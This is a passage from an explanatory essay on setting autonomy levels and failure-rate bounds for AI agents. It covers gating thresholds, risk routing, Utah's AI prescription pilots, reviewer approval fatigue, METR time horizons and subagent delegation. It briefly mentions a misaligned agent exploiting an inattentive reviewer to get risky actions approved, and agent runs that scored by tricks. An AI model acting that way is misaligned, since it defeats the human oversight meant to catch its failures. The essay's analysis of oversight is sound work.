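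Both numbers become stricter at higher levels because fewer people can notice a failure or a wrong estimate. The 1% at level 4 fits the example of the $20 review. A team whose failures cost $100 could allow level 4 at a much higher failure rate, while one that handles medical records might refuse it even at the lowest rate it could demonstrate.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* rejects the idea that an agent's autonomy should follow from its capability, and treats the level as the developer's choice. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. A user may also want to stay involved to learn a skill, or because someone has to answer for the result. This is a good objection to reading the table as a schedule for raising an agent's autonomy. A bound sets the highest level that the evidence supports,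 and a team can have good reasons to stay below it.

The essay also proposes an "assisted evaluation" to measure how much user involvement an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its accuracy is below a threshold T, a standby user begins to approve and reject actions, then gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches T. The least involvement needed to reach T determines the agent's level. Setting T to 99% resembles setting a limit of r = 1%, but the procedure has no ε. An agent that got all 20 tasks right alone would count as level 5, although its failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

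Tuan and Sanyal come closer to tying autonomy to a failure-rate bound. They define four levels, from suggesting actions to working alone, and each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass rate. They treat this as a design requirement and did not test it. In their implementation, an agent that passes 95% of its scenarios may be deployed, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's approval first, and anything lower is blocked. These cut-offs mean little without the number of scenarios. Each test suite in their pilot had 30 scenarios. An agent that fails one of 30 passes more than 95%, but the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 15%, even if the scenarios are a random sample of its work.

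The level also doesn't specify what the agent can read or change. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services, defines each level of autonomy by the tools an agent can read with, the tools it can change things with, and the gates it cannot bypass. An agent investigating a slow service might be allowed to query any log, but its proposal to undo a recent release would have to pass policy checks and then a trial on a small part of the system. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for those that change configurations or act on their own, where a team would most need a bound.

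### Safety integrity levels

Engineers already define safety levels by failure probability. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels for safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has one set of failure-probability bands for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and another for functions that act more often or continuously.

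| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Designers start from the hazard and work out how much the safety function must reduce the risk. The required reduction determines the level, which sets the permitted range of failure rates and the methods they must use to develop the system. The standard regulates methods because testing alone could not show that a system meets the lowest rates.

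For an LLM agent, the nearest equivalent of the valve is a gate or monitor, since the bands cover only dangerous failures of the part that prevents harm. The second set of bands is a useful warning because agents act so often. Suppose an agent tries to change the live database without a backup once a week, and the monitor fails to stop it 1% of the time. The monitor would let through a dangerous change about every two years, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That falls short even of level 1, although a 1% failure rate sounds like level 1 or 2. Tuan and Sanyal note that enterprise agents have no comparable standard, so a team that wants such bands has to choose its own.

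### Granting autonomy task by task

A team can give an agent more autonomy on some tasks than on others. If a learned scorer or LLM judge scores each result, a gate can accept everything above a threshold without review and escalate the rest to a person. The agent then works alone on the upgrades that look safest. The hard part is choosing a threshold that keeps the failure rate of the accepted group below r.

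*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a general method for this that treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The team takes past tasks with reliable labels and counts the failures among those the threshold would have accepted. As in the previous section, the threshold qualifies if, at a true failure rate of r, the probability of seeing so few failures is at most ε. With r at 1% and ε at 5%, a threshold that accepts 400 past tasks with no failures qualifies, because 0.99⁴⁰⁰ is 1.8%. If one of the 400 failed, the probability of at most one failure is 9.0%, so the threshold doesn't qualify, even though only 0.25% of the accepted tasks failed.

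A team will usually want to compare several thresholds, and each test gives a bad threshold another chance to pass by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one such error in N independent tests of bad thresholds as 1 − (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the chance of an error in each test. For 20 bad thresholds and an ε of 5%, that is 64%. Thresholds tested on the same tasks aren't independent, so the real figure will be lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

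The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides ε by the number of thresholds. With 20 of them, each has to pass at 0.25%, which takes 597 accepted tasks without a failure instead of 299. Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this increase. Before looking at the labels, the team orders the thresholds, normally from strictest to loosest. It then tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first that fails. The table shows how this might go with 2,000 past upgrades.

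| Threshold | Upgrades accepted | Wrong | Chance of so few failures at a rate of 1% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 0 | 1.8% | Qualifies |
| 0.90 | 650 | 1 | 1.1% | Qualifies |
| 0.85 | 900 | 4 | 5.4% | Fails, so testing stops |
| 0.80 | 1,200 | 5 | 2.0% | Not available |

The team can use 0.90. It can't use 0.80, even though that threshold would have passed on its own, because testing each threshold at the full 5% is valid only if the team stops at the first failure. To approve any bad threshold, the procedure must pass the first bad one in the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list is. In the *Learn then Test* experiments, this method found usable settings considerably more often than Bonferroni's correction.

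If the starting threshold is too strict, the procedure can stop without approving anything. A threshold of 0.99, for example, might accept only 100 of the past upgrades. Even if none of them failed, the probability would be 37%, so the procedure would stop immediately. To avoid this, the team can use separate data to choose the starting threshold. *Learn then Test* also allows starting from several thresholds and dividing ε between them.

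The guarantee has the same form as the failure-rate bound and isn't specific to agents. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the method to limit the share of bad items in a list of recommendations, starting with very short lists and lengthening them until the test fails.

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. It picks the loosest threshold at which (accepted failures + 1) / (past tasks + 1) is no more than a chosen limit, and guarantees that the risk stays within that limit on average over possible sets of past tasks. It has no ε, so the risk at any particular threshold may exceed the limit. In this form, it also limits the share of all tasks that are both accepted and wrong, rather than the share of accepted tasks that are wrong. A gate that accepts 10 of 2,000 upgrades, all of them broken, has a risk of 0.5% by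 this measure. The first method is therefore more relevant to a team that is about to stop reviewing accepted work.

In the example, a threshold of 0.90 saves 650 reviews, or $13,000. If 1% of those upgrades are wrong, which is the limit, the failures that reviewers would have caught cost $10,400, leaving a net saving of $2,600. This assumes that future upgrades resemble the labelled ones and that the agent and the scorer haven't changed.

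### Routing by risk in a working system

The threshold sorts tasks by how likely they are to be wrong. A system can also sort them by how much harm they could do. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe a system of this kind that runs on a commercial platform for managing chains of shops. Each task receives a risk score,

R = 0.35 × type of operation + 0.25 × number of objects affected + 0.25 × crosses a boundary + 0.15 × recent failure rate of similar tasks

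where every item runs from 0 to 1. Reading data counts as 0 for the type of operation, and a change to many objects at once counts as 0.7. If such a change also crosses from one brand to another, the score is already about 0.5 before the number of objects and the failure history come in. The cut-offs are 0.25 and 0.60, and Pan and Hou set them and the weights using 120 tasks that experts had labelled.

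Low-risk reading tasks take a light path, with one agent and a gateway that checks permissions. Most changes take a standard path, where a separate model call, the critic, reviews the plan first. The full path adds a verifier that checks the result and an agent that tries to repair failures. A task moves to a stricter path if, for example, the agent on the light path tries to change something. The agent can't move the task back. On every path, the gateway stops risky calls until a person confirms them.

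| Path | Share of tasks | Success rate | High-risk operations without review | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 54.7% | 92.1% | 1.2% | 8.4 s |
| Standard | 30.4% | 86.5% | 0.3% | 26.1 s |
| Full | 14.9% | 83.8% | 0.0% | 41.7 s |

The system succeeded on 88.9% of 537 real tasks from four weeks of use, with a 95% confidence interval from 86.2% to 91.4%. When every task took the full path, the success rate was 85.2%, because needless checks led to timeouts and interruptions. Routing also cut the average cost per task from $0.098 to $0.041 and the average time from 42.1 to 22.4 seconds. Removing the critic raised the share of high-risk operations that escaped review from 0.5% to 6.3%.

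The 0.5% measures whether the system reviewed risky operations, not whether the results were right, so it isn't a failure rate. About 11% of tasks still did not succeed. Pan and Hou don't separate the failures the system recognised from the wrong results it delivered as finished, so the residual failure rate is unknown. It may not be small, since the light path has no verifier, and without the verifier 15.1% of the tasks the agent called complete were incomplete.

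The routing also started about 3.4% of tasks on the wrong path, and only the later triggers can catch a dangerous task that starts on the light path. The results come from the developers' own platform and cover a single month. They are decent evidence that uniform checking wastes money, but provide little evidence of how far anyone could trust the work that passes.

### Utah's prescription pilots

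In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne through a service from Nolla Health (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how the pilot loosens human oversight in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards, every day. In the third stage, physicians review a weekly sample.

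With ε at 5%, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3% if all 100 cases in the first stage were free of failures, and about 0.6% after 500 clean cases. These limits are calculated here, not taken from the state's rule, and they assume independent cases, reliable physicians and later patients who resemble the early ones.

A record with no failures is also unlikely if every disagreement counts as a failure. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At 96% agreement, the chance of 100 cases in a row without a disagreement is 1.7%. Four disagreements in 100 cases would give an upper limit of 8.9% on the disagreement rate, and 20 in 500 would give a limit of just under 6%. Disagreement isn't the same as harm, since two physicians may also choose different creams. The state can accept such loose limits more easily because the possible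 harm is small. The system handles only adults without severe acne, and it picks from a fixed list of topical treatments.

Two other pilots in Utah concern renewals of existing prescriptions. For Legion, whose system renews psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce sets numerical conditions. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly samples follow. These conditions apply to the observed rate of agreement, so meeting them doesn't show that the true rate is as high. A system with a true disagreement rate of exactly 2% has a 44% chance of passing the first stage. If a system passes the second stage with nine disagreements, the upper limit on its true disagreement rate is about 1.6%, not 1%.

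Legion's rules handle rare catastrophes separately, in line with the cost rule. If the system detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, it must pass the patient to a clinician at once, however good its average record is.

The other renewal system, Doctronic, covers nearly 200 common drugs. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and later a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class is sensible because a good record with asthma drugs doesn't show much about how the system handles blood pressure drugs. If all 250 renewals in a class are clean, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.2%.

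Sampling also determines how long a problem can go unnoticed. If physicians look at 10% of renewals and catch 80% of the failures they look at, they find 8% of all failures. On average, 12 or 13 failures will have happened by the time they find one. This average is the same at any failure rate, but at a lower rate that many failures take longer to occur.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, despite its staged approach. The Utah Department of Commerce declined in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were still approving every renewal. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports another criticism, that there is little information on how well the system performs and no plan for an independent evaluation. These gaps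 matter for any failure-rate bound because much of the data comes from Doctronic.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer always catches 80% of failures, but that share probably falls as the agent improves. Someone who has read a hundred upgrades without finding a fault has little reason to read the next one closely. Osmani calls this approval fatigue and observes that every request starts to feel the same. People then grant the agent much wider permissions than it needs to stop the requests.

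If the reviewer tires and catches only 20% of failures instead of 80%, the threshold in the first example rises from 1.25% to 5%. Applied literally, the rule now implies that the team should stop reviewing an agent with a 3% failure rate, because the reviews catch so few failures. It would be better to restore the catch rate to 80%, which would reduce the share of results left wrong after review from 2.4% to 0.6%.

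For the same reason, there may be little difference between an agent at level 4 and one at level 5. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* compares an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a single simple approval to do so, and describes their risks as similar. It adds that a misaligned agent could take advantage of an inattentive user to get risky actions approved.

Most of the evidence for fatigue among people who supervise agents comes from practitioners' experience, and some of it is mixed. Osmani recalls an Anthropic study in which users with around 750 sessions approved actions automatically more often than users with fewer than 50, but also interrupted the agent more often. The more experienced users may have been supervising differently rather than less.

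A team can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known faults. If reviewers find 24 of 30 planted faults, the estimate is 80%, though real faults may be harder to spot. Reviewers should catch more if they are sent fewer, more doubtful cases and fewer false alarms. Pan and Hou's critic raised false alarms in 5% to 8% of cases, but the system resolved about 70% of these itself, so users had to deal with false alarms in fewer than 2% of cases. Osmani mentions another solution, in which Codex passes some approvals to a separate reviewer agent. That agent won't get tired, but it may miss the same faults as the first agent.

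### Whose failures count

A bound on the average failure rate can be correct while one group gets most of the failures. Suppose 95% of a service's users write in English and have a failure rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% write in another language and have a failure rate of 10%. The overall rate is 0.975%, which satisfies a limit of 1%. Nolla's system chooses partly from photographs of the face, so its failure rate could differ by skin colour. A sample of 500 patients with an average failure rate near zero could include very few people with the darkest skin.

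The remedy is to compute a separate bound for each group, which takes 299 trials without a failure per group for a limit of 1%, or 459 if the team wants at most a 5% chance that any of five groups' bounds is wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the state began with basic safety measures and plans to collect data on effects in specific patient groups later. Until it does, the state can't tell from the pilot whether a low average failure rate holds for every group.

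The cost rule has a similar weakness, because the organisation that pays for the reviews may not bear the losses. If a failure costs $2,000 but the company pays only $200 of it, the company saves money by dropping reviews at any failure rate below 12.5%, whereas the threshold would be 1.25% if it paid the full loss. Liability rules can correct this. The Stanford article mentions a concern that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm. In the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, which gives Nolla a reason to count patients' losses in its own calculation.

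## How reliable agents are now on tasks that can be checked

A team that hasn't yet tested an agent on its own work has to start from published success rates. The most widely cited come from METR, which measures how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. These figures estimate the solve rate p before any gate filters the work, and a good verifier can make the residual failure rate much lower.

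### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times people on self-contained tasks that a program can score. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task. The people know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new hire, and probably less for someone who knows the code.

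An agent then attempts each task six times. METR looks for runs that earned their score through a trick and corrects the scores where necessary. For each model it fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

where t is the length of the task, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

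Both horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

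### The newest figures

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the best agents. None was longer than 30 hours, and from May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new measurements, which use much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably a 50% horizon, the figure METR usually leads with.

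The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that METR's figures for it were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's post on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) gives about 12 hours at 50% and implies a little over one hour at 80%, a ratio of around ten. If GPT-6 Astra's ratio is in the same range and its 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be roughly four to seven hours.

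The headline figure is therefore five or ten times too long for a team that wants four out of five attempts to succeed. The size of the gap also shows that task length is a rather weak predictor of success. GPT-5's curve is so shallow that it predicts failure on 14% of 15-minute tasks and success on 27% of eight-hour tasks, whereas an agent with a steep curve would complete nearly every task below its horizon and almost none above it.

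The November measurements also include tasks that require judgement, where results are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. On the first task, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. One likely reason for the weaker results is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can score each attempt immediately. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

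Ordinary work at AI companies also seems to be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. By Naam's figures, which Faisal summarises, the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The chart-based estimates for the same models are about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the longer horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, and because the companies' tasks may include some that nobody could complete. Even if the gap is overstated by a factor of five, a team with messy tasks should expect much shorter horizons than METR's figures suggest.

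### Extending the curve to 99%

The levels of autonomy that need little human review require failure rates of 1% or less, so the 99% horizon would be more useful than either published one. The fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = T₅₀ × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For GPT-5, the two published values determine β. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), which gives β ≈ 0.81. At 99%, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, and the horizon is about 29 seconds. The table compares this with a Weibull curve through the same two points, the kind of curve Hamilton fitted.

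| Required success rate | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 8 min |
| 95% | 3.7 min | 2.8 min |
| 99% | 29 s | 14 s |

The two curves are almost the same at 90% but differ by a factor of two at 99%. Small errors in the data change the 99% estimate even more. The logistic curve would give a 99% horizon of 14 seconds if GPT-5's 80% horizon were 20 minutes instead of 25, and 54 seconds if it were 30 minutes. The safest conclusion is that GPT-5's 99% horizon was far below its 80% horizon, and probably too short for much useful work.

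METR doesn't report 99% horizons for similar reasons. METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is close to the 299 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 1%. The scoring would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, so every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. The tasks would have to be very short too, and it is hard to design such tasks and time people on them.

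Even the 80% horizon is partly an extrapolation. The curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks affect its height at short ones, and vice versa. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Removing a few failures on easy tasks had made the curve steeper.

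### Always, sometimes or never

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent can do half of the tasks, or that it has a 50% chance on each one. METR found that GPT-5 was somewhere in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them.

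The average failure rate therefore describes only a minority of these tasks well. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, the average failure rate is 50%, but two thirds of all failures come from tasks that the agent never completes. Retrying can't help with those, so even a perfect verifier and unlimited attempts would raise success on the whole group only from 50% to 67%.

A team that can tell the three groups apart can delegate tasks in the first group and keep the rest, but six runs are too few to show that a task belongs in the first group. An agent that succeeds on a task 80% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding six times in a row. With ε at 5%, six successes in six runs only show that the failure rate on that task is below 39%.

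### Pass@k and pass^k

Two common measures combine repeated attempts in opposite ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with solve rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

and a benchmark reports the average over its tasks. The table applies this to two groups with an average success rate of 50%. In the mixed group, the agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on a third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. In the uniform group, it succeeds half the time on every task.

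| Attempts (k) | Mixed group: pass@k | Mixed group: pass^k | Uniform group: pass@k | Uniform group: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 42% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 66% | 34% | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Pass@k is the right measure when a sound verifier can pick out the correct attempt, as in LLM-Modulo. With a fallible verifier it is too optimistic, because the verifier may accept a wrong attempt before it reaches a correct one. Pass^k suits an agent that has to do the same job repeatedly, such as a refund assistant that gets the same request from five customers. An agent with a 90% success rate on that request has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) but only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5), so a developer who publishes only pass@k can make an erratic agent look nearly perfect.

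Estimating either one from a few runs takes some care. If an agent succeeds in four of six runs, its estimated success rate is 67%, and cubing that gives a pass^3 of 30%. This method gives results that are too high on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the cube by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The unbiased estimate is the share of sets of three runs in which every run succeeded. Six runs form 20 sets of three, and four of those contain only successes, so the estimate is 20%.

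### Consistency, rephrasing and confidence

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measured several other aspects of reliability that a success rate leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. τ-bench (where τ does not mean the true acceptance rate) simulates airline customer service. Of its 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors, such as wrong reference answers, so the study's main results use the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

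Their score for consistency is the average over tasks of

(2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the score means little without the success rate. Consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Agents mostly took the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

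To test the effect of wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rephrase each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". They divided the success rate on the rephrased tasks by the rate on the original tasks. Success rates fell much more for some models than for others, and the latest models were only modestly better. Yet most models still performed well when a fifth of their tool calls failed or when the data came back in a different format. Tests used to set a failure-rate bound should therefore word tasks the way users write, because a test in which every request follows one template could miss many failures.

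The agents also rated their confidence after each task, so their calibration and discrimination could be measured. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify the 20 failures. An agent that reports 60% after every success and 50% after every failure is badly calibrated, but a gate that escalates every task rated below 55% would catch all its failures.

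Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A system that decides what to escalate needs discrimination more than calibration, because a team can compensate for a biased score by changing the threshold but can't recover information that the score doesn't contain. On tasks like GAIA's, an agent's confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding which results a person should review.

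Over the two years that the models span, accuracy rose much more than the overall reliability score, which rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings. Results were better on safety, which the score leaves out. The newest models broke fewer of the airline's rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

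A sample of 26 tasks is small, so even an agent that completed all of them could have a failure rate of up to 11%. The researchers used only one harness per benchmark, and another might change the results. They also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Errors in the benchmark affect measured calibration as well as accuracy. An agent that gives a correct answer with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and calibration improved when the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

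### How far to trust the horizons

METR's estimates have wide margins of error, mainly because they depend on few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model was the same. The new estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

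A handful of tasks can therefore change a result. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks. Most of that difference comes from four machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Training on similar tasks would also raise the horizon, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers already concentrate on the kinds of task METR uses. It counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most in the original suite, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

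The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. These errors flatten the curve, because agents fail some tasks labelled short that are really long and pass some labelled long that are really short. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR can't rule out much larger corrections or none at all. Part of the gap between the two horizons may therefore come from measurement error rather than unreliable agents. Most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates, so the problem remains.

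*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined another source of bias. METR ignores failed human attempts, although a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer. Including these attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike cancels out of the trend.

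In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (October 2026) questioned the time-horizon scale with a statistical reanalysis of 26 AI systems' results on the 228 tasks, estimating how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are also hard to pin down, because a small change in success rate shifts them a lot. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in that range, which is one more reason to distrust the 29 seconds calculated from it.

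The harness seems to matter less in METR's tests than in others. When METR moved its original tasks to different evaluation software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Both changes are well within the margins of error. A more basic problem is that automatic scoring can count unusable work as a success ("When code passes its tests and is still wrong" covers METR's comparison with human review).

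### Does enough capability make an agent reliable?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will improve anyway as models get better. This has to be true near a success rate of 100%. An agent that averages 99% has a pass^5 of at least 95%, however its failures are distributed across tasks. At an average of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, depending on that distribution. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents that were mostly well short of perfect, so their results don't show what would happen near 100%.

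METR's data partly support the objection. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects the same of horizons at higher success rates. When METR compared ways of fitting the curve, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks used the same slope for every model. With a common slope, a model with twice another's 50% horizon also has twice its horizon at every other success rate, including 99%.

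But the horizons at higher success rates are starting from a very low level. With GPT-5's slope and a doubling every 3.6 months, the success rate on a task that the best agent completes half the time today would reach 80% in about nine months and 99% in almost two and a half years. The second figure depends on the doubtful extrapolation to 99%, and both assume that the trend continues. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's results and gets very different forecasts from them, even though they give similar results for the past.

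Teams may also use better agents for harder work. If an agent's horizon doubles and its tasks become twice as long, the curve predicts the same failure rate. METR adds that even if the agent then needs half as many interventions, each may take a person longer because the agent fails in more complicated ways.

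## Coding agents that delegate to subagents

METR's time horizons describe one agent working through a task alone. For larger jobs, coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex let a main agent act as planner and divide the work among subagents, which carry out the parts. This saves time and uses less of the main agent's context (the text a model works from). It also makes it more likely that every part passes its own checks but the combined program is wrong.

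### How delegation works

Suppose an agent has to upgrade a library in a repository with four modules. Going by Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers, delegation in Claude Code works roughly like this:

1. The main agent splits the upgrade into four parts and writes a prompt for each.
2. Each prompt starts a subagent with a new context. The subagent receives the prompt, its own standing instructions, its tools and usually the project's instruction file. It does not receive the main agent's conversation or anything the main agent has read.
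3. The subagent searches, edits and tests files, normally while the main agent carries on with other work.
4. Its final message goes back to the main agent. The searches and test output behind that message do not.
5. The main agent combines the results and should then test the whole program.

Subagents start in the same folder as the main agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a setting that gives a subagent its own copy of the repository instead. Subagents in separate copies can't overwrite each other's files, but somebody then has to merge the copies.

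Delegating to subagents mainly saves space in the main agent's context. Willison (2026), who develops the data tool Datasette, notes that models generally accept at most about a million tokens and often perform better below 200,000. If four subagents each read 150,000 tokens of code and return a 2,000-token report, the main agent's context grows by 8,000 tokens instead of 600,000. Independent subtasks can also run in parallel, so together they take only as long as the slowest one. A subagent can have fewer tools than the main agent or use a cheaper model.

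However, information gets lost at each handover. Suppose the main agent has read in the release notes that version 2 of the library returns times in UTC instead of local time. If it leaves this out of a subagent's prompt, the subagent has to rediscover the change or will handle times incorrectly. The subagent's report may also omit a decision that affects the other modules.

Subagents can also make conflicting decisions while they work. Suppose two of them know about the change to UTC. One upgrades the module that loads records and makes it convert each timestamp to local time. The other upgrades the module that prints reports and makes it do the same conversion just before printing. Both modules pass their own tests, because the report module's tests supply times in UTC, as version 2 does. But the merged program converts each timestamp twice and prints the wrong hour.

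Claude Code can also start a fork, a subagent that begins with a copy of the main agent's conversation, which gives it the background it would otherwise lack. A fork still returns only its final message, and two forks can still make conflicting decisions. A gate on each subagent's work would accept both halves of the time conversion. Catching the error requires a gate on the merged program, with a test that follows a record from loading to printing.

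### Two agents with one feature each

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how often two agents' work fits together. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same repository, and each must add one feature without being told about the other's. The two features usually affect the same code, but they are compatible, since the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests. The agents work in separate copies of the repository and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as indentation, and runs the tests for both features.

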